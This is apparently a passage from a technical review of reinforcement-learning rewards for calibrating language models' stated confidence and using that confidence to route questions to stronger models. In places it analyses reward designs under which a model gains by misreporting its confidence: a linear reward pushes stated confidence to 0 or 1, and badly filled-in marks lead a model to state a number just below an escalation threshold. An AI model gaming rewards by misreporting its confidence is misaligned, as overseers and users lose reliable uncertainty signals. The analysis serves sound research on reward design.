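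As in the series of bets described earlier, a model that states confidence q in effect answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. An honest q is the best choice at each threshold, so it remains the best choice however the trainer weights them. The average is therefore a proper scoring rule, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves in general form. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the rewards are

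- for a right answer, the integral of w(t) from 0 to q
- for a wrong answer, minus the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) from 0 to q

The weight 2(1 − t) gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' combined reward. Weighting all thresholds equally gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which the paper calls the *Brier-log hybrid*. The hybrid penalizes confident errors more than the combined reward does because it puts more weight on high thresholds, where the penalty for an error is largest.

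*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* used this kind of reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. On SimpleQA, which is unlike the training problems, the model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was far lower. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, it could raise the logarithm of its ratio of right answers to errors by 0.81, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5.

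Training for a single threshold can still work better at that threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, trained with Reinforced Hesitation, with an RLCR-style model that abstained whenever its stated confidence was too low. The two approaches scored about the same when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. But it needs a separate training run for each threshold.

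### Penalizing errors that training has reinforced

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, penalize confident errors without asking the model for a confidence. Their method, ACE, compares the model with a reference model, the version from which training started. For each wrong response, it calculates

c = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

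If c is positive, training has made the error more likely. Ordinary GRPO gives all the errors in a group the same negative advantage. ACE multiplies each error's advantage by 1 + α ln(1 + e^c), where α is usually 1, and does not change the advantages of correct answers.

| Kind of error | Example value of c | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (now more likely) | 2 | 3.13 |
| Exploratory (about as likely as before) | 0 | 1.69 |
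| Self-correcting (now less likely) | −3 | 1.05 |

This measures how much the probability of a piece of text has changed, not how confident the model is that an answer is right. A wrong solution gets a multiplier of 3.4 if its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, but only 1.5 if its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the model is far more likely to write it in the second case. ACE also has no effect when every attempt in a group is wrong, because the advantage it multiplies is zero.

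In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the number of tokens in the response, which makes the multipliers much more alike. In a 500-token error, a c of 50 becomes 0.1 and gives a multiplier of 1.74, while a c of −50 becomes −0.1 and gives 1.64. Much of ACE's effect may therefore come from penalizing all errors about 1.7 times as heavily. Training with a fixed multiplier of 1.7 would test this.

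The experiments measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@32 on MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.0%, 93.5% | 73.4%, 91.3% | 74.2%, 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.2%, 90.6% | 69.4%, 88.6% | 70.1%, 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1%, 84.8% | 52.9%, 79.3% | 54.1%, 81.5% |

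GRPO made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would (Pass@32). ACE improved both, raising Pass@32 by 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points. On AIME 2025, the Pass@32 gain was 1.2 to 2.7 points. Adding ACE to DAPO, a GRPO variant already designed to preserve variety, produced smaller gains of 1.2 to 1.7 points on MATH-500.

For large k, Pass@k mainly reflects the diversity of a model's solutions, not its calibration. A model whose solutions vary widely can have a high Pass@32 and still output a confidence of 0.99 with every answer. ACE also reduced the share of errors that had become more likely during training, but it penalizes those errors directly.

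### Asymmetric penalties that keep confidence honest

Trainers who want to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence can't just multiply the penalty for errors. A model would then no longer get the highest expected reward by reporting its true confidence, which is also the problem with the margin-separated reward.

The condition for honest confidence is that a small rise in q changes the two rewards in the ratio (1 − q) to q. The size of these changes can still differ from one confidence level to another. If they are larger at high confidence, overstating confidence lowers the expected reward more than understating it does.

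*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* uses this freedom to arrange rewards from overconfident to underconfident. The plain outcome reward, which never penalizes overstatement, is at the overconfident end. The combined reward treats overstatement and understatement equally, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the underconfident end. Families of rewards with an adjustable strength, such as Overconfidence-4, fall between these three. The table compares three of these rewards for a model that is right 70% of the time. The last two columns show how much expected reward the model loses by stating 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7.

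| Reward | Right at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 | Loss from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 1.00 | −0.51 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Combined reward | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.047 | 0.130 |

All three rewards are highest at 0.7, so a perfectly trained model would state the same confidence under each. Real training is imperfect, and a small penalty for overstatement does less to correct a model that starts out overconfident. In the paper's experiments, models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident. The exception was Qwen3 on DeepMath-103K, which the paper attributes to frequent formatting errors.

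The Brier-log hybrid is also the reward mentioned earlier that lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath-103K, probably because it gives the model a weaker incentive to be right when its confidence is low. On the easier BigMath problems, it gave almost the same accuracy as the combined reward.

### A reward that is linear in confidence

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a model to judge whether a source supports a claim. Most of its reward depends on the evidence, reasoning and verdict that it writes, but one term depends on its stated confidence q. The term adds 0.15q if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10q if it is wrong. Its average value is

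0.15pq − 0.10(1 − p)q = (0.25p − 0.10)q

This is linear in q, so the best confidence to state is always 0 or 1. The model earns the most by stating 1 if p is above 0.4, where the bracket is positive, and by stating 0 if p is below 0.4. For example, a verdict with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.075 at a confidence of 1 but only 0.053 at an honest 0.7.

The problem is worse here because there are only two possible verdicts. A model that picks the more likely one is right at least half the time, so reporting a confidence of 1 is always its best choice, even when it is almost guessing.

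The term is the abstention rule for a single threshold, t = 0.4, scaled by the stated confidence. A single threshold can show only whether the model's probability of success is above or below it, so eliciting the probability itself requires a range of thresholds.

Yuan and colleagues justify the unequal weights on the grounds that a confident error does more harm than a confident right answer does good. That would call for a larger penalty than bonus, but their bonus is larger. Swapping the weights would raise the threshold to 0.6 but still wouldn't make honest confidence optimal. They evaluate accuracy and the quality of the written output, so we can't tell whether the model's confidence became extreme. The confidence term is small, at most 0.15 out of a maximum reward of 1.28, but no other part of the reward encourages the model to report its confidence honestly. Replacing the term with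 a small Brier penalty would provide that incentive.

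## When does trained confidence improve routing decisions?

An abstention rule compares a model's chance of being right with a fixed threshold. If a system can pass the question to a stronger model instead, the best choice also depends on how likely that model is to succeed. A calibration reward depends only on the first model's confidence and whether its answers are correct, so it helps estimate only the first of these two probabilities.

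### The routing rule

Suppose a small local model has answered a question. The system can keep the answer or *escalate*, which means sending the question to a stronger model. Let p_L be the probability that the local answer is right, p_S the probability that the stronger model would be right, and c the cost of the call as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Keeping the answer is worth p_L on average, and escalating is worth p_S − c. The system should therefore keep the local answer when

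p_L ≥ p_S − c

The table applies this to two questions with a call cost of 0.1.

| Question | Local model | Stronger model | Value of escalating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Keep |
| B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Escalate |

A router that escalates whenever local confidence is below a threshold cannot get both questions right, because any threshold that escalates B also escalates A. The right choices are to keep the local answer to A and escalate B, for a total value of 1.28. A threshold between 0.40 and 0.70 does the opposite, for a total of 0.95. That is worse than keeping both local answers (1.10) or escalating both questions (1.13), even though the local confidence is perfectly calibrated.

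Learning which questions to escalate requires grading the stronger model's answers as well as the local model's. Escalation helps when the local answer is wrong and the stronger model's is right, and does harm in the reverse case. If both are right or both are wrong, it only adds cost. A calibration reward can teach the local model to state 0.40 confidence on question A and 0.70 on question B, but only the stronger model's results can show that A is the one to answer locally.

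### When local confidence is enough

Local confidence is enough to decide when to escalate if the questions with the lowest confidence also gain the most from escalation. This holds if the stronger model is about equally reliable on every question. If p_S is always 0.98 and a call costs 0.1, the system should keep any answer with a confidence of at least 0.88. It also holds if p_S rises more slowly than p_L as questions get easier. In the example, p_S rises by 0.63 from A to B while p_L rises by only 0.30, so local confidence is not enough, because B gains more from escalation despite its higher confidence.

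Jitkrittum and colleagues analysed in 2023 when confidence is sufficient for this decision. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much it helps. It compares escalating the least confident answers with escalating the same number at random. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a_L(1 − a_L)(AUROC_L − ½) − a_S(1 − a_S)(AUROC_S − ½)

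Here a_L and a_S are the accuracies of the local and stronger models. AUROC_L is the AUROC of the local model's confidence for predicting whether its own answers are right, and AUROC_S is the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting whether the stronger model's answers are right. With accuracies of 60% and 80% and an AUROC_L of 0.8, the gain is 5.6 percentage points if AUROC_S is 0.6, but 0.8 points if it is 0.9.

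Confidence raises both AUROCs when it mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model. Bouchard measured the effect by simulating confidence scores for eight real models. Each score had an AUROC of 0.90 for its own model's answers, but the scores differed in how much they reflected general difficulty. General difficulty was defined as the share of the other seven models that failed the question. The table shows the gain over random escalation, in percentage points.

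| Benchmark | Own errors only | Half difficulty | Mostly difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 3.9 | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.2 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

A calibration reward trains a model to use any sign that its answer may be wrong, including the question's general difficulty. A higher AUROC after calibration training therefore doesn't guarantee better routing.

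Developers can also train a score to predict directly how much escalation would help. Following Jitkrittum and colleagues, Bouchard used the next model's mark minus the current model's mark as the target. The table compares this with predicting only whether the current model is right. It shows the percentage points two-model routing gained over the best single model at the same budget, averaged over the five benchmarks.

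| What the score predicts | Using token probabilities | Using the text of the question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's correctness | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Benefit of escalating | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Training on the benefit did better in eight of the ten individual comparisons. But an untrained score, based on how concentrated the token probabilities were, gained 5.5 points, so the extra training improved very little on this simplest signal.

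The choice of stronger model can matter more than the signal used to decide which questions to route. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) used disagreement between five sampled answers to route questions from the same 360-million-parameter model to each of two stronger models. Accuracy rose by an average of 26 points with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and 3 points with a larger model from the small model's own family. These figures are rough because each test had only 20 to 50 questions. On one test, the small model's score before routing was 70% in one experiment and 40% in the other.

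### Calibration or ranking?

A router can compare confidence with a fixed threshold, such as the 0.88 above. This requires calibration, because if a model gives 0.95 confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, the router will keep all of them. The router can instead send a fixed share of questions to the stronger model, such as the 30% with the lowest confidence, because the budget allows that many calls. This requires only that confidence rank the answers well, since halving every confidence value would still send the same questions to the stronger model.

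Rescaling a finished model's confidence therefore makes no difference when the share is fixed. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* that the two standard methods they use do not change the ranking. Rescaling also adds little if developers choose the threshold by testing on questions with known answers, because the best threshold moves with the confidence scores. Calibration matters more when the threshold comes directly from costs, or when a system compares one model's confidence with another's.

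Hao and colleagues make that second kind of comparison. Their method works as follows:

1. It rescales both models' confidence on a validation set, so that the numbers mean the same thing.
2. It sorts the validation questions into equal-sized bins by the small model's confidence.
3. In each bin, it subtracts the small model's average confidence from the large model's.
4. It keeps the small model's answers in the bins with the smallest gaps and escalates the rest.

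To route a new question, the method needs only the small model's confidence, which determines the question's bin. Unlike a single threshold, it can keep the small model's answers at 0.40 confidence and send questions at 0.70 to the large model, if the large model's advantage is smaller at 0.40. It still treats all questions in a bin alike, so it can't separate two questions on which the small model is equally confident when the large model can solve only one of them. The reported savings are large, with almost no loss of accuracy, in both image classification and language tasks.

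### Calibration rewards with a fixed threshold

In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare an outcome reward with calibration rewards in the same router. The local model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The stronger model has 32 billion parameters and correctly answers 69.0% of the 500 mathematics problems in the main test. The router sends a problem to the stronger model when the local model's confidence in its answer is below 0.69. This threshold follows from the routing rule, assuming that calls to the stronger model are free and that it has a 69% chance of being right on every problem.

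The paper's own system, COREA, adds a reward for stating a confidence close to the group's pass rate. The table also includes a probe that reads the internal activity of the model trained on the outcome reward. The random figures are calculated from the accuracy of each model alone.

| Local model's training and confidence | Escalated | Accuracy | Accuracy if escalated at random | Cost compared with always using the stronger model |
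|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, stated | 1.0% | 57.6% | 57.7% | −82% |
| Outcome reward, probe | 41.7% | 63.3% | 62.4% | −36% |
| Outcome and Brier, stated | 72.5% | 66.3% | 65.3% | +3% |
| COREA, stated | 59.9% | 67.5% | 64.0% | −7% |

The model trained on the outcome reward almost never stated a confidence below 0.69, so it escalated almost none of its wrong answers to the stronger model. The calibration rewards fixed this and raised the system's accuracy by 9 to 10 points, mostly because the system used the stronger model far more often. Compared with random escalation, the Brier-trained model gained only about 1 point and COREA about 3.5.

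The Brier-trained system also cost slightly more than using the stronger model for everything. Each escalated question required an answer from both models, and the stronger model's answers to those questions were longer than average. A well-calibrated local model can therefore save no money if its confidence is low on most questions.

### The CalibSFT routing test

CalibSFT prepares a model for calibration training by teaching it to use a wider range of confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests whether this improves routing on 4,828 mathematics questions. The local models are versions of Qwen3-8B, and the stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash, answers 82.6% of the questions correctly.

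The paper sets the threshold on half the questions and tests it on the other half. It limits the share of questions on which the router keeps a wrong answer that the stronger model would have got right. The threshold is the lowest that keeps this share below 1% or 2% with 95% confidence. The table shows the share of questions escalated.

| Calibration method | 1% limit, without CalibSFT | 1% limit, with CalibSFT | 2% limit, without CalibSFT | 2% limit, with CalibSFT |
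|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% | 60.3% | 45.9% | 39.2% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 67.4% | 55.3% | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 71.7% | 98.7% | 51.2% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 77.4% | 82.9% | 33.3% |

CalibSFT reduced escalation by an average of 12.3 percentage points at the 1% limit and 27.7 points at the 2% limit. The average at the 2% limit depends heavily on CoCA and DCPO, where escalation fell by almost 50 points. It fell by about 7 points for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, which use proper scoring rules.

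CoCA and DCPO escalated the same share under both limits when used without CalibSFT, probably because they gave the same confidence to more than half of their answers on similar mathematics problems. A threshold can't split a group of answers with identical confidence, so the router has to keep or escalate them all. With more distinct confidence values, the router can choose among more escalation rates.

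Lower escalation sometimes came with lower overall accuracy. At the 2% limit, RLCR's overall accuracy was 83.3% without CalibSFT and 82.5% with it. The limit covers only the harm from keeping a local answer, not the benefit when the local model is right and the stronger one is wrong. This benefit explains how some systems scored higher than the stronger model alone.

All the models in this test had already trained with a calibration reward, so the results support preparing a model for such training but do not show how much the reward itself improves routing.

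### R2V Agent

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate router for agents, which carry out a task in many steps. The router can call a stronger model at any step. It takes 15 numbers as input, including the small model's uncertainty, scores from a simple verifier, and how far the task has progressed.

The training labels come from runs in which the small model attempts tasks alone. Every step in a run is labeled 1 if the run eventually fails and 0 if it succeeds. The router estimates the probability r that the run will fail, and its loss includes the Brier score of r. Another term penalizes routers that do well on average but badly in the worst conditions, such as when tools malfunction.

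Let c be the extra cost of calling the stronger model and κ the penalty for staying with the small model in a run that fails. Staying costs κ times the failure risk, so escalating is better when the risk is above c/κ. Hemadri and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of errors in the estimate:

average extra cost ≤ κ × average error in r

An estimation error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true risk, which means the true risk is closer to the threshold than to the estimate. For example, with κ = 1, a threshold of 0.10, a true risk of 0.12 and an estimate of 0.08, the router wrongly stays local. The resulting loss is 0.02, which is less than the 0.04 estimation error. Good calibration therefore guarantees near-optimal decisions under this cost model.

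But the cost model has no penalty for failure after escalation, so it treats the stronger model as if it always succeeds. With κ = 1 and c = 0.1, it would escalate both questions A and B. The labels can't correct this because they come only from the small model's runs.

The assumption is reasonable in the experiments, where the stronger model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The table shows the success rate and the share of steps escalated, averaged over four small models.

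| Method | HumanEval+ (programming) | TextWorld (household tasks) | TerminalBench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9%, 0% | 64.6%, 0% | 81.1%, 0% |
| Token uncertainty | 92.9%, 0.8% | 64.6%, 0% | 87.4%, 4.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.4%, 26.6% | 98.4%, 99.9% | 95.0%, 66.0% |
| R2V | 94.3%, 0.6% | 98.2%, 41.7% | 93.3%, 33.9% |
| Stronger model alone | 98.8%, 100% | 98.7%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% |

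R2V made the largest difference on TextWorld, where it nearly matched the stronger model with less than half the calls. On TerminalBench, it used about half as many calls as the hand-written rules but succeeded slightly less often. These are averages, and results differed widely between small models. On TerminalBench, R2V escalated 16% of steps with one small model and 67% with another, though the success rates were almost the same.

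R2V also has more information than the token-uncertainty router, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Brier loss. Removing the verifier scores for one of the small models lowered its TextWorld success rate from 98.3% to 62.6%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on basing the calibrated confidence on useful signs of failure.

### Accurate models with uninformative confidence

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small models that choose actions in the video game Doom. A set of rules determined the right choice for each of the 600 test decisions. The router sent the least confident 30% of decisions to a larger reasoning model, which was right 69% of the time. The last column shows the gain in percentage points over sending a random 30%.

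| Local model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | −2 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | +5 |
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | +15 |
| doomGemma (trained on the game) | 86% | 0.05 | 0.86 | +3 |

Among models not trained on the game, neither accuracy nor calibration was a good guide to how much routing by confidence would help. Kev 9B and Strands Decider were among the most accurate, but routing by their confidence was no better than chance. The base version of Laya was slightly less accurate but gained far more from routing. The two best-calibrated models had an ECE of 0.10 but AUROCs of only about 0.7.

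Laya's confidence was high in fights, which the model handled well, and low when the right move was to leave the level, which it handled badly. Within each type of situation, confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Routing by confidence still worked well because the model's accuracy differed so much between types of situation.

Whether routing improves accuracy also depends on the other model. doomGemma's confidence was well calibrated and tended to be higher on correct answers, and routing by confidence beat routing at random. But escalating 30% of its decisions to a larger model lowered accuracy from 86% to 84%, because the larger model was worse at the task.

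Some of these differences come from the order of the options. When Bailo shuffled them, the base Laya's AUROC fell to 0.72 and its gain to 7 points, while Kev 9B's AUROC rose to 0.70. Strands Decider still gained nothing. Across nine models and both orders, a higher AUROC usually went with a larger gain (rank correlation of 0.87). The study compares existing models and does not test whether a calibration reward would improve their confidence.

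### Missing baselines and inverted signals

A signal can look useful for routing when it only measures how hard a question appears. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, by Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), recommends comparing every signal with a simple measure of difficulty. They tested Google's Gemma 3 models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on artificial arithmetic problems. The main signal was disagreement among ten answers from the small model. The table gives AUROC for predicting that the small model is wrong and for predicting that escalation would fix the error.

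| Signal | GSM8K, small model wrong | GSM8K, escalation fixes it | Arithmetic, small model wrong | Arithmetic, escalation fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Low token probability | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Difficulty | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Disagreement predicted the small model's errors about equally well on both sets. But on the arithmetic problems, a short program that counted digits and operations predicted those errors just as well without running any model. On GSM8K, disagreement clearly beat the difficulty measure, even though that measure used the number of steps in the reference solution, which a router would not have.

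Every signal except token probability on GSM8K predicted the small model's errors better than it predicted whether escalation would help. Difficulty is a particularly poor guide to the benefit of escalation because both models solve the easiest questions and fail the hardest. Escalation helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty, so a router that escalates the hardest questions first wastes many of its calls.

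On the arithmetic problems, the small model's wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than its right ones, the reverse of what routing on low probability assumes. All four measurements showed this pattern, although none was conclusive by itself. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that harder problems lead to longer working, which contains more of the predictable connecting words that raise the average probability. They have not tested this explanation.

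They also recommend checking how much a perfect router could gain. Its accuracy exceeds the stronger model's by the share of questions that only the small model gets right. This share was 8.8% on GSM8K but only 2.1% on the arithmetic problems, so no signal could have improved accuracy much there, and the main benefit would have to be lower cost.

### The cost of measuring doubt

Sampling several answers to measure disagreement can cost more than it saves. If the small model generates k answers to every question, the router escalates a share r, and the stronger model costs γ times as much per answer, routing is cheaper than always using the stronger model only if

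γ > k / (1 − r)

In the GSM8K test, the router was most accurate when it escalated 56% of questions to the stronger model, reaching 52.8% compared with 48.4% for the stronger model alone. But with ten samples per question from the weaker model, routing would save money only if γ, the cost of a call to the stronger model relative to a sample from the weaker one, were at least 23. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate γ at about 12, so the system cost 39% more than using the stronger model for everything. With five samples and a combined signal, the router reached 52.0% and cost 8% less than using the stronger model for everything.

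Stated confidence has an advantage over repeated sampling for routing because the model writes it along with its answer. A calibration reward may therefore be worthwhile even if it only matches the ranking from repeated sampling, as long as the model keeps any written analysis short.

Routing between two models is usually enough when the signal needs no extra answers. In Bouchard's experiments with such signals, two-model routing improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

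### When the system never checks its doubts

The training methods in earlier sections grade every answer the model gives. A system that learns from real use may get much less feedback. If it keeps the local model's answer, it doesn't find out what the stronger model would have said. If it escalates, users see only the stronger model's answer, and often nobody checks the local one.

Suppose the local model states a confidence of 0.3 on tax questions, and the system escalates anything below 0.6. If the model later becomes good enough to answer 80% of these questions correctly, the system gets no feedback showing the improvement, so the model continues to state 0.3 and the system continues to escalate. If the model instead states 0.9 on questions it gets right half the time, the system keeps those answers and the errors show up in the feedback. Learning from use therefore tends to correct overconfidence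 but not underconfidence.

Filling in the missing marks carelessly makes this worse. If escalated answers get a calibration reward of 0, which is the maximum Brier reward, the model can earn it every time by stating a confidence below the threshold. Using the stronger model's mark also distorts confidence. If the local model has a 30% chance of being right and the stronger one 90%, stating the true 0.3 brings an average penalty of 0.45, while stating 0.59 brings only 0.19 and still leads to escalation. The model would learn to state a number just below the threshold.

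If a verifier is available, the simplest remedy is to check the local answer even when the system escalates, which requires no further generation because that answer already exists. Without a verifier, the system can keep a small random share of the answers it would normally escalate. For example, it might keep 50 of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.3. If 40 of those 50 turn out to be right, the model was clearly underconfident. If the 0.3 was accurate and the stronger model is right 90% of the time, keeping them causes about 30 additional errors, which may be too many in fields such as medicine.

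Escalating a random share of confident answers shows how often the stronger model would have done better, which is the second piece of missing information. R2V's training provides the first piece because the small model finishes its runs alone, so the outcome is known even when it was unsure. But those runs don't show whether the stronger model could have succeeded where the small one failed.

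## Do the gains hold on new tasks, with faulty verifiers and in agents?

Most results so far come from models that answer the kind of question they trained on, with a verifier that is nearly always right. Calibration is harder to keep when the questions are unfamiliar, the verifier makes mistakes, or the task takes many steps.

### Unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics, and their mathematics models on five datasets outside mathematics. The table shows averages over these new tasks.

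| Trained on | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA | Outcome | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Outcome | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Combined | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
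| Mathematics | Combined, after warm-up | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Training with the outcome reward made calibration on new tasks worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the error, to an ECE of 0.21. That is still high, and the same model's ECE on HotpotQA itself was only 0.03.

A model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every new question would have a Brier score of about 0.25. The model trained on HotpotQA with the combined reward does better than this, and the one trained on mathematics does worse. The comparison is demanding because nobody knows a model's average accuracy on a new task in advance, but it does show that the mathematics model's confidence was still far from reliable.

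The last row is the version that first imitated 500 written analyses of doubt. It has the best calibration of the mathematics models, but its accuracy is 8.7 percentage points below the outcome-trained model's and also below the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge. The average combined reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, is 0.20 with the imitation stage and 0.23 without it, so the stage did not help on new tasks.

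Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in contradictory answers was consistent. They sampled several attempts at each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. They argue that this total should not exceed 1 if only one answer can be right. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. They were often higher on new tasks, though less so than for the outcome-trained model.

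A model can be calibrated even if its confidences in conflicting answers add up to more than 1. Suppose a model is right in 70% of its attempts and always states 0.7. When two attempts at the same question give different answers, their confidences add up to 1.4, because the model states each one without considering the other attempt. The disagreement is further evidence that either answer could be wrong, so someone who asks twice and gets different answers should trust both less.

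The confidence was still useful for combining attempts. Across HotpotQA and the six new datasets, weighting each attempt's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than taking a plain majority vote or choosing the most confident answer.

### What a faulty verifier does to each reward

Both rewards depend on the verifier's mark, so both inherit its mistakes. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The chance that it accepts the answer is

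0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

A calibration reward is highest when the model states 0.65, because the reward compares confidence with the verifier's mark and not with the truth.

More generally, let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. If its errors are otherwise random, the best confidence to state is

f + (1 − f − m)p

In the example this is 0.2 + 0.75p. An answer that is certainly wrong gets 0.2, and one that is certainly right gets 0.95. The model overstates its chances when p is below 0.8 and understates them when p is above 0.8.

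The factor in brackets, often called J, is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses it to study how verifier errors affect models that learn to write code. As long as J is positive, a better answer still earns a higher outcome reward on average, so the best answer stays the same and learning is only slower. Random errors do more lasting damage to the calibration reward, because they change its optimum for as long as they continue.

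A faulty verifier can distort a model's confidence much more than it lowers its accuracy. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With the same reversals, the best confidence under a calibration reward would be 0.4 + 0.2p, where p is the true probability that the answer is correct, so it would always lie between 0.4 and 0.6, however easy or hard the question. Llama 3.1 8B tolerated less noise and collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

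### How often verifiers are wrong

The table gives three error rates from Gupta and Joshi and the confidence a model would learn from each verifier if the errors were random. The first two rates come from MATH-500, and the third comes from test sets in which researchers had corrupted answers artificially.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Best confidence, p = 0.3 | Best confidence, p = 0.6 | Best confidence, p = 0.9 |
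|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Training with a rule-based checker makes a model underconfident, because the checker's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers written in an unexpected form. Training with the language model judge makes the model too confident in weak answers and not confident enough in strong ones.

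In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses to mathematics questions from four training sets. They used GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human graders, to judge which answers were right. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest set. They also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models. A stronger model could therefore learn to understate its confidence by more, because it solves problems whose answers are harder to match.

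Tests for computer programs tend to err in the other direction, by accepting programs that are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that more thorough tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the stricter tests made mistakes too. In another study, an attacker was given several attempts to find a change that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

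### Correcting for known errors

If trainers know the verifier's error rates, they can reverse the formula after training. In the example, a stated confidence of 0.65 becomes (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.60. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same idea to calibrate image classifiers and similar networks using noisy labels. The method needs only the average error rate in each confidence bin. Estimating that rate is much easier than identifying which labels are wrong.

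The correction uses a single pair of error rates, so it fails when the errors depend on something the model can detect. Suppose a checker rejects "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5". A model that learns this pattern will state low confidence whenever it writes a fraction, and its confidence will partly reflect formatting.

A verifier's error rates also change as the model changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A correction estimated at the start of training could therefore be badly out of date by the end.

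Some questions have no single right answer for a verifier to check. If seven of ten people label a message as harmful, a majority vote records it simply as harmful, and a model trained on such votes learns to state a confidence near 1 instead of 0.7. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that correcting confidence with all the annotators' labels gave 55–87% lower ECE than a standard correction based on majority votes. Using one randomly chosen label per example came within 0.6 percentage points of using them all, because individual labels are noisy but on average reflect the disagreement that a majority vote discards.

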